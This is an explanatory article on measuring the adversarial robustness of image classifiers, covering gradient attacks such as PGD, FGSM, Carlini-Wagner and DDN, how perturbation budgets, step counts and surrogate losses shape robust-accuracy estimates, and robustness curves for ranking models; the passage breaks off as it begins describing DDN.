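# Preset perturbation budgets, step counts and loss functions in gradient attacks, and their effect on robustness estimates

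## What a gradient attack measures and why settings must be chosen first

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the last layer computes a raw score for each label, called a *logit*, before the network turns the scores into probabilities. The network returns the label with the highest logit. Such a network can label almost every picture in a test set correctly and still mislabel one of those pictures when someone changes it too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks since about 2013, partly to train classifiers that resist it and partly to test whether the training worked.

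Evaluators usually measure a classifier's robustness with a gradient attack. With full access to the network, the evaluator computes how its output would respond to a slight change in each pixel value, then changes the picture in the direction that most worsens the output. The evaluator does this for every picture in a test set and reports the share that the classifier still gets right. That share depends on the classifier, but it can also change with each of several settings that the evaluator has to fix before the attack begins, including how large a change the attack may make, how many steps it takes and which function's gradient it follows.

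### Robust accuracy and why an attack only bounds it

An attack adds a change δ to a picture x with true label y, where δ is a list of numbers with one entry per pixel value. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so limiting it caps the change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest size allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

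The norm and ε together determine which changes the attacker can make, and in this field "threat model" usually means that set of changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, uses the term more broadly to mean the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the attacks relevant here, the attacker normally aims for any wrong label and has complete knowledge (the "white-box" setting), so only the capabilities remain to be specified.

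An adversarial example is a picture x + δ, with δ inside the allowed set, that the classifier gives a label other than y. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly at x and at every allowed x + δ. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* and point out that checking every allowed δ is generally computationally intractable.

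Robustness is hard to measure because it is a claim about every allowed perturbation. An evaluator can estimate ordinary accuracy from a random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, but random sampling reveals little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack replaces random trials with a directed search, which is far more efficient. It is still a search, though, so it can show that a failure exists but not that there are none.

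When an attack finds an adversarial example, the evaluator can confirm it by measuring its distance from the original image and running it through the classifier once. This proves that the classifier is not robust on that input. When the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists within ε or the attack missed it, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the result alone. Measured robust accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy plus the share of test inputs whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so it is an upper bound on the true value for that test set.

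Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, observe that test loss is an unbiased estimate of expected loss, whereas the loss measured under an attack is biased below the true worst-case loss. Only a better search for adversarial examples reduces this bias, however many test images are used. They call the shortfall a model's *obscurity* to the attack, and it was very large for several published defences. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes), kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation but less than 10% under their stronger attacks. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fell from 75% to zero. In the same comparison, a network trained on adversarial examples started at 47% and lost little. A common cause of the large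 drops is *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

### The general procedure

Nearly all gradient attacks on classifiers are variants of *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Despite the word "descent", the attack tries to raise the classifier's loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of PGD, which for an ℓ∞ limit is as follows.

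1. Pick a starting point inside the allowed set, either the original picture or a random point near it.
2. Run the current picture forward through the network and compute a loss, a number meant to be higher the closer the classifier is to an error.
3. Run backward through the network to get the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Take a step. The most common rule keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount α, the step size.
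5. Project: pull any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Check the label. If it is wrong, the search is over; otherwise go back to step 2, up to K times.
7. If K steps have found nothing, restart from another point, up to N times.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 to 5 is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ),

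where L is the loss and Proj is the projection. Each pass costs one forward and one backward run of the network. The number of such runs that an attack may spend is its *query budget*, and it mounts quickly: Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, put an attack of 20 to 100 steps at roughly 40 to 200 times the cost of simply classifying the picture.

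The one-step case is older than the general scheme. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the *fast gradient sign method*, FGSM, which starts at the original picture and takes a single step of the full size ε:

x + ε · sign ∇L(x, y).

The reasoning behind FGSM started from linear models. If a score is a weighted sum w·x, a change δ shifts it by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score most. The increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with mean absolute weight m. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift in the score. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. Such a model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified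 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

A deep network is roughly linear only near the point where one computes the gradient, so a single long step can overshoot or follow a direction that stops increasing the loss halfway. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as a crude attempt to find the highest loss in the allowed set and PGD as a more powerful one.

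### Why the search cannot begin without them

A gradient attack requires a perturbation budget ε, a loss L and a step count K. The classifier doesn't determine any of these, and the search is undefined without them, so the evaluator must choose them before running the attack.

Without ε, the allowed set has no boundary, so the projection in step 5 has nothing to project onto. Success also becomes trivial, because an attacker who can change anything can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even a finite limit can be too large. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. They therefore expect any attack without a limit to reach 100% success eventually, and treat failure to do so as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. *Minimum-norm attacks* search for the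 smallest successful change, so they need no fixed ε during the search, but converting the distances they return into a robust accuracy still requires a threshold. *Fixed-budget attacks* look for any error within a given ε.

The loss is needed because the quantity of interest, the count of errors, gives a gradient method nothing to follow. For a single picture the count is 0 while the label is right and 1 once it is wrong. It is flat on both sides of the boundary between labels and jumps at the boundary itself, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the first step would go nowhere. The attack has to climb a *surrogate loss* instead, a smoother function that ought to rise as an error comes nearer. Two surrogates are common. Writing z for the logits, cross-entropy is

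−z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ),

the function that most classifiers minimize in training. The *margin loss* is

max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y,

the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs.

A surrogate loss can be higher for a correctly classified picture than for a misclassified one. For example, an attack on a three-class network might produce two candidate pictures. On the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.34 and the other two classes 0.33 each, so the label is right and the cross-entropy is 1.08. On the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.55, so the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.80. An attack that only maximized cross-entropy would therefore select the first picture. The margin loss never ranks a correctly classified picture above a misclassified one, but its gradient can still lead a search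 to a poor local maximum, and the surrogate that works best varies from model to model.

The step count must be set in advance for a different reason. An attack can stop once it succeeds, but until then there is no general way to tell whether it should continue. The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the input, so it can have many separate peaks, and reaching the top of one does not reveal how high the others are. Doldo and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended ImageNet network typically succeeded within three steps (the median, at ε = 4/255), while some images given to defended networks needed thousands, with no way to know beforehand which images those would be. Carlini and colleagues mention cases that took a million steps. The evaluator therefore picks a number of steps and accepts whatever the attack has found by then. Even the attacks described as parameter-free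 in Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) set their own step size but leave the number of steps to the evaluator.

One narrow exception is that an evaluator can stop a PGD run with a fixed step size once it starts to loop. Doldo and colleagues noticed that when an input resists attack, such a run often cycles through the same few points on the edge of the allowed set. Each step depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat itself forever, and stopping it causes no loss of accuracy. The loop proves only that this run cannot succeed, since an attack with another starting point or another loss might still work. The test also fails for methods with momentum, where the next step depends on earlier ones as well.

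The best evidence that PGD misses little in practice comes from Mądry and colleagues. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found many distinct local maxima of the loss, with tightly clustered values and no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist where such methods rarely reach. Their experiment compares PGD only with itself, so it cannot measure what PGD never finds. Measuring that requires knowing the true worst case from another source, which is available for small networks.

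### The setting that defines the question

The perturbation budget ε is part of the definition of robust accuracy, while the step count and loss affect how closely an attack estimates it. Software libraries group all three as "hyperparameters", which hides this difference. Suppose one laboratory measures 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 and another measures 45% at 8/255 on the same network. Both figures may be right, because they measure accuracy under different budgets. Now suppose that both use 8/255, and one gets 50% with 20 steps while the other gets 45% with 200. The true value is at most 45%, so the first figure is too high by at least five points. With the test set, norm and ε fixed, the lowest valid measurement is always the closest to the true value, but this rule can't rank measurements made at different values of ε.

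A robustness claim should state the norm, ε and the attacker's access, but not a step count or loss, because a real attacker is free to choose both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Carlini and colleagues add that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. A claim of robustness "against 20-step PGD" therefore covers only that attack, though readers tend to take it as a claim about the classifier's robustness in general.

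The separation is clear in principle but less so in practice, because ε also affects how hard the question is to answer. At a given step size, a larger allowed set takes more steps to cross, and Carlini and colleagues say that the number of steps needed generally grows in proportion to the distortion allowed. So an attack that is adequate at one ε may be too weak at a larger one.

### What complete verification shows about the gap

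A *complete verifier* is a program that, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one for networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Some units are always on or always off within the allowed set. The verifier gives each of the others a variable that is either 0 or 1, which lets it express the network as linear constraints involving these variables. The limit ε adds a pair of constraints for each pixel value. A solver then searches for a point that satisfies all the constraints and makes a wrong logit exceed the true one. It works through the combinations of 0s and 1s, discarding whole groups at once where it can, until it finds such a point or rules out every combination.

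Like PGD, this method requires a value of ε, because without one there is nothing to verify. It requires no surrogate loss, because the error condition is written directly as an inequality between logits. It also requires no preset number of gradient steps, because the solver has its own stopping criterion. Evaluators set a time limit, here 1,200 seconds per input, and record any input that reaches it as undecided. When a gradient attack runs out of steps, by contrast, they count the input as robust.

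Tjeng and colleagues applied both methods to networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For one small convolutional architecture, trained separately for each value of ε, the verifier settled every test image. Converted from error rates to robust accuracies, their results are these:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy measured with PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
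| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

At the smallest ε, PGD is nearly exact, which fits the optimism of Mądry and colleagues. At the largest, it overestimates the network's robustness by almost ten points. Each row is a different trained network, so the trend is not purely an effect of ε. The inputs that PGD missed tended to be those whose nearest adversarial example lay only just inside the limit, where the region of successful perturbations is smallest. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) made a similar check on an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and found that the attack's results were often within 6.6% to 13% of the provable optimum.

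Attacks are still useful where exact answers are possible because exact verification is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method can become impractical as the network grows. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. Tjeng and colleagues handled a network of more than 100,000 units, but it had been trained with a method that makes verification easier. When a network with the same architecture as in the table was trained on PGD examples instead, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds, and the verifier could only place the error rate between 4.21% and 7.21%.

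*Incomplete verifiers* save time by analyzing a simpler set that contains every output the network could produce. They fail to certify some robust inputs and so underestimate robust accuracy, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between them. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) measures its progress by the gap between its own lower bound and PGD's upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes a choice between approximate bounds and complete verification, which takes more computation. For most classifiers of practical size, people report the upper bound from an attack.

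### An example small enough to check by hand

Consider a picture with two pixel values and a linear classifier with two classes. Let the true-class logit exceed the wrong-class logit by

0.6 − (2δ₁ − δ₂),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the two values. (This gap is the margin loss with its sign reversed, and for simplicity the pixel values can move freely in both directions.) With no change the gap is 0.6 and the label is right. The classifier errs once the gap drops below zero. Under an ℓ∞ limit the best attack raises the first value and lowers the second by the same amount, which closes the gap at three times that amount, so the boundary lies at 0.6/3 = 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the logits tie, and any larger limit admits an error. Under ℓ2 the same boundary is 0.6/√5, about 0.27, away, and under ℓ1 it is 0.3 away. The norm belongs to the question too.

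With ε = 0.3, the true answer is "not robust". Suppose PGD starts from the original picture and uses the margin loss with a step size of 0.05. The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so its sign is (+1, −1) and each step reduces the gap by 0.15. After three steps the gap is 0.15 and the label is still right, so an evaluator who chose K = 3 wrongly records the input as robust. The fourth step reduces the gap to zero. The fifth reduces it to −0.15 at the point (0.25, −0.25), which is within the limit, so an evaluator who chose K = 5 records an error. If either evaluator had used the error count as the loss, the gradient would have been zero at the start and no number of steps would have moved the picture.

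Besides taking more steps, an attack can find the error by taking a larger step or starting from random points. FGSM takes one step of 0.3, reaches a gap of −0.3 and succeeds where three smaller steps failed, so a step count means little without the step size. From a uniformly random point in the allowed set, three steps of 0.05 succeed with probability 5/16, and ten such restarts find the error about 98% of the time.

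With ε = 0.15, the gap can shrink by at most 0.45, which leaves 0.15 in the classifier's favour. PGD reaches the corner (0.15, −0.15) on its third step, and the projection keeps it there however many more steps it takes, so "robust" is the correct verdict. The three-step attack at ε = 0.3 stopped at the same point with the same gap, but "robust" was the wrong verdict at that budget.

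## Choosing the perturbation size: one value or a whole curve

Because ε is part of the question, no attack can show which value is the right one. Most evaluators settle the matter by convention and take the value that earlier papers used, which is usually one of these:

| Dataset | Norm | Customary ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 |

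### Where the customary values come from

The three values for colour photographs are also those of RobustBench, a widely used public leaderboard of robust classifiers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that they took thresholds already established in the literature, on the understanding that a change of that size should not alter a picture's true label. In May 2026 the RobustBench software's documentation still ranked CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 0.5 and used 4/255 in its ImageNet example, although the newest entries in its ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 dated from 2024. RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, so 0.3 remains in use only through individual papers.

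The earlier literature doesn't explain the values much further. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list the usual thresholds for MNIST (0.1 and 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and say they know of no reasons given for them. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and their published networks became common targets for new attacks. Later papers could compare their figures directly with these by using the same ε, which is a good reason to keep a value but doesn't explain why it was first chosen. Even the rounding passed from paper to paper. On the 2020 version of RobustBench's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, six entries note that they use 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

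Risse and colleagues suggest judging ε against the distance between the two closest pictures in the data that belong to different classes. Under ℓ∞ they measured 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Every classifier must give up some accuracy or some robustness once ε reaches half that distance, not the full distance as they assume. The picture midway between the two is then within ε of both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. The limit is therefore 0.44 for MNIST, about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs.

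The customary values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass this test comfortably, but so do many others. On CIFAR-10, for example, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 all pass. The test is also lenient, since a person may start to doubt what a picture shows long before it is halfway to a picture of something else.

The customary limits for different norms are also not equivalent. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the customary ℓ∞ limit, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.4 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is almost thirteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

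### The case for one value

A fixed ε lets people compare results from different years. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench. The best entry on the 2020 page reached 65.87%, and the best in the 2026 documentation reached 73.71%. If every paper chose its own ε, each could report the size at which its method looked best, and readers couldn't compare the results.

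Testing one value also takes less compute than testing a whole curve. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, and tries each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. With one value, the evaluator runs this sequence once per model. The claim is easy to state, and anyone who measures a lower figure can correct it.

Fairness is also a reason to test a defence at the perturbation size it was trained for, since failing at 32/255 doesn't contradict a claim of robustness at 8/255. Many defences train on perturbations up to a chosen size, and RobustBench tests them under threat models that correspond to their training. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested defences under threat models they had not trained for and used excessively large perturbations.

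### How a single value can mislead

Testing at the perturbation size ε used in training can be misleading, because a training method can lower the measured error by moving the classifier's decision boundary just beyond that ε, without making the network much more robust at any larger size. Risse and colleagues plotted error against perturbation size for networks trained for ε = 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. The slope changed at about 0.1, which a test at 0.1 alone could not have revealed. They read the change as a possible sign of overfitting to that threshold.

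A single value can also decide which of two methods looks better. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one ε. They then tested small CIFAR-10 networks, all with the same architecture but trained in different ways. Converted from error rates, the robust accuracies of four of them were:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss | Margin regularization plus adversarial training | Margin regularization for several norms |
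|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. These results are upper bounds from PGD with a software library's default settings, so the one-point difference at the bottom right means little. The comparison with robust-loss training is harder to dismiss, because adversarial training leads by 5 points at the smallest size and trails by 19 at the largest, and all three sizes are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use.

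Testing at two or three sizes helps, but it can't guarantee that the same classifier will have the lower error at other sizes. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every size on one list and the higher error at every size on the other. Their construction places the data along a line and gives each classifier one boundary, far from the other's. Some data points lie near the first boundary and others near the second, at staggered distances. As ε grows, it reaches points near each boundary in turn, and the classifier with the lower error changes each time. The proof doesn't establish how common such reversals are among real classifiers.

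### The robustness-perturbation curve

The alternative is to report robust accuracy at every ε. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the input x, with d(x) = 0 if the label is wrong from the start. For N test inputs, the *robustness-perturbation curve* is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / N.

The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε in this way. Other papers use names such as "security evaluation curve", and Risse and colleagues plot the error instead, which flips the curve vertically.

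Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on this curve. Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report another point, the median perturbation size, which is the ε at which half of the attacks succeed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object in *AttackBench* that neither number shows how an attack behaves at larger sizes, where continued failure may point to a faulty implementation.

A minimum-norm attack can supply the whole curve from one run per input. If the smallest successful perturbation of a picture has size 0.7, the classifier is robust on that picture at every ε below 0.7 and fails at every ε of 0.7 or more. To plot the curve, the evaluator counts, for each ε, the inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

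A fixed-budget attack tests a classifier at only one perturbation size, ε. If the attack succeeds at 0.5, the classifier also fails at every larger ε, but the result doesn't show whether a perturbation of 0.3 would have been enough. If the attack finds nothing at 0.5, the evaluator still has to test 0.6. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) draw this contrast between their minimum-norm attack and the fixed-budget attacks PGD and AutoAttack.

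Repeating the attack at each size can take many queries. To approximate AutoAttack's curve, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran it on each model at ten sizes and joined the points with straight lines. On one CIFAR-10 model, a single size took 7,566 queries per picture. Each of their minimum-norm runs used at most 1,000 queries and returned a distance that they could compare with any ε.

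A robustness curve computed from minimum-norm distances is only as accurate as those distances. If an attack returns 0.9 for a picture whose true smallest adversarial perturbation is 0.7, the curve wrongly counts that picture as robust at every ε between 0.7 and 0.9. A poor minimum-norm attack therefore produces a complete curve that is too high.

### Two models that change places

Ten inputs per model are enough to show how a ranking can reverse. Suppose that the exact smallest perturbations are known. For model A they are 0.4 for five inputs and 2.0 for the other five. For model B they are 0.3 for two inputs and 0.7 for eight. Counting the inputs that remain gives both curves:

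| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| from 0.3 to just under 0.4 | 100% | 80% |
| from 0.4 to just under 0.7 | 50% | 80% |
| from 0.7 to just under 2.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2.0 and above | 0% | 0% |

The leader changes twice as ε grows. An evaluator would find A ahead at ε = 0.35, B ahead by 80% to 50% at ε = 0.5, and A ahead again by 50% to 0% at ε = 1.0.

The curves also show that model B is moderately robust on most inputs, while model A is fragile on half the inputs and very robust on the rest. Someone who expects perturbations of at most 0.5 should prefer B, regardless of the results at 1.0.

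### How far rankings move among published models

Scionis and colleagues looked for such reversals among 30 published robust classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 test images for each combination of model and norm. They recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten values of ε: the customary one and nine percentiles of the smallest perturbations found for each model. The range of ε therefore differed between models. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as ε varied. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved at least two places.

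Some of these changes in rank probably reflect small differences in accuracy. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the top three models scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. A slight change in ε can reorder models with such close scores, but the new order gives little information about them.

Other reversals are too large for that explanation. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ2 size of 0.5, model C19 has a robust accuracy of 71.1% and model C9 has 58.9%, yet C9 overtakes C19 at larger sizes. On ImageNet at 4/255, model I3 has a robust accuracy of 53.9% and model I1 has 45.2%, and their order also reverses at larger sizes.

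Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had been trained against ℓ2 perturbations, one of them against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations as well. Most of the others had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and there is little reason to expect their ℓ2 curves to fall at the same rate. A leaderboard limited to models trained for ℓ2 might therefore be steadier than you would expect from the figure of 17 in 20. The ImageNet test is closer to how RobustBench works, because it used the ℓ∞ norm and all ten models had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

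### Ranking models by the whole curve

To rank models without picking one ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI). For each test picture, they take the largest of the smallest perturbations found across all the models in the group. These maxima describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every picture as the best real one, and they call its curve the *defense frontier*. The index compares areas:

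DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defense frontier).

Both areas run from ε = 0 to the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. A model that matched the best of the group on every picture would score 1, or 100%. The distances come from a combination of minimum-norm attacks limited to 12,000 queries per picture.

The area under the curve is the mean smallest perturbation over all pictures. A picture with d(x) = 0.7 adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 to 0.7 and nothing afterwards, so it adds 0.7/N to the area. In the example, the mean is 1.2 for model A and 0.62 for model B. Every model in a group has the same denominator, so the DOI ranks them by this mean. The frontier sets the scale of the scores, so adding a model to the group can change every score but not the order of the models already there.

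The resulting order can differ a good deal from the one at the customary ε:

| Model and test | Robust accuracy at customary ε (rank) | DOI (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| C19, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.1% (4th of 20) | 59.5% (8th) |
| C8, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.2% (14th) | 73.9% (3rd) |
| C9, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 58.9% (16th) | 60.4% (7th) |
| I3, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 53.9% (1st of 10) | 75.0% (4th) |
| I1, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 45.2% (6th) | 74.1% (5th) |

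In the first pair of crossing curves, the DOI reverses the order found at the usual perturbation size and puts C9 narrowly ahead of C19. In the second pair, it keeps I3 ahead of I1, but by less than one point. Scionis and colleagues also found that the order hardly depended on the query limit. When they raised it from 4,000 to 12,000, six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm kept exactly the same ranking. This is evidence that the distances were accurate enough for ranking, but it doesn't show whether the area is the right measure to rank by.

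### What replaces the choice of ε

Any score of this kind is a weighted average of the curve,

score = ∫ w(ε) ρ(ε) dε,

where w(ε) states how much robustness at each size counts. A test at one ε puts all the weight at that size. The DOI gives equal weight to every size from zero to the end of the frontier. So it does remove the need to name one ε, but it puts a choice of weights in its place, and "equal" is as much a choice as any other.

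In the example, model A has the larger whole area, 1.2 against 0.62 for model B. A's five inputs at 2.0 contribute 10 of the 12 units in its total. If the evaluator stops at ε = 0.7, A's area shrinks to 0.55, below B's 0.62. The two models tie when the cut-off is 0.84. Someone who considers perturbations above 0.8 irrelevant, perhaps because they could change the true label, should therefore rank B first, while someone who counts all perturbations should rank A first. With the DOI, the cut-off depends on the single hardest picture and the model that does best on it. That cut-off has no obvious connection to the perturbation sizes an attacker would use or a person would overlook.

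Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a model is strong at small or large perturbations, and they advise users to consider where on the curve robustness matters to them. Users who follow this advice must again make a judgement about ε, but it is less arbitrary than reusing a value from earlier papers, because they can state their reasons and readers can use the published curve to try other weightings of ε.

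When one model's curve lies above another's at every perturbation size, the weights don't affect their ranking. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, model C9's curve after 4,000 queries was below model C6's after 12,000 at every size. More queries could only lower C9's curve further, so Scionis and colleagues would reject C9 after 4,000 queries. This assumes that C6's curve is final, but a stronger attack might lower it too.

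Plotting a full curve still requires choosing a norm, and that choice can change the ranking. By the DOI, C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2, while C8, which was trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranks first under ℓ1 but 16th under ℓ∞. For a two-class linear classifier, Risse and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, by a factor that depends on the weights. In the two-pixel example, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is always 3/√5 times the ℓ∞ distance. But two linear classifiers can have different factors, so their curves may cross under one norm and not under another. For deep networks, even the shape of the curve can change with the norm.

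## Searching for the smallest perturbation with DDN

The minimum-norm attacks used to produce these curves have a harder search than PGD, which only has to keep the perturbation within a given size. They have to shrink the perturbation while keeping the label wrong, and no simple formula projects an image onto the set of images that a network misclassifies. Each minimum-norm attack therefore needs a workaround with its own settings.

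### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its constant

One way is to turn the condition on the label into a penalty. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built the best-known attack of this kind. When any wrong label will do, it minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + C · max( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ , 0 ).

Here ‖δ‖₂² is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The penalty after it is the negated margin loss, cut off at zero, so it is zero once the model misclassifies the input. The constant C sets the weight of this penalty relative to the squared length.

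The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows why no single C suits every picture. Its logit gap is 0.6 − (2δ₁ − δ₂), and its boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.268. For a perturbation of length t in the best direction, the function to minimize is t² + C(0.6 − √5·t) until the gap closes. The minimum is at t = C√5/2, which falls short of the boundary whenever C is below 0.24. With C = 0.12, even a perfect optimizer stops halfway and finds no adversarial example. For any two-class linear classifier, the smallest C that reaches the boundary is

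2 × (distance to the boundary) / (length of the gradient of the logit gap).

An image twice as far from the decision boundary therefore needs a C twice as large. If a network gives the same labels but its logits are ten times as large, C needs to be only a tenth as large.

In a deep network both quantities vary from picture to picture. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and recorded the best C for each picture. The values ranged from about 0.0005 (2⁻¹¹) to 32 (2⁵). Adversarially trained networks often needed a higher C, which fits the formula if their boundaries lie further from the pictures.

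Carlini and Wagner explain that if C is too large, the first steps go wherever the label changes most easily, almost regardless of length, and the search ends with a longer perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, their attack rarely succeeded with C below 0.1, while with C above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore use a modified binary search to look for the smallest C that produces an error. This choice only approximately minimizes the perturbation. Its result was within 5% of the best they found with any C in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

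The search is slow because each trial value of C requires a separate optimization. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they tried 20 values of C with 10,000 steps each, a total of 200,000 steps per adversarial example. Rony and colleagues used nine values with up to 10,000 steps each, and needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images.

Fixing C can save time, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. But a fixed C misses many adversarial examples. Rony and colleagues tested this on MNIST with attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label, after tuning C and the learning rate for the dataset. For the hardest target label of each picture, a single C with 100 steps succeeded on 31.7% of pictures, four values of C with 25 steps each succeeded on 69.9%, and the full search succeeded on all of them.

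### How DDN works

DDN (*decoupled direction and norm*) stores the perturbation's length separately and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. It has no penalty and therefore no C. Rony and colleagues write the length after k steps as ε_k. Despite the symbol, this is a trial size that changes at every step, not a perturbation budget.

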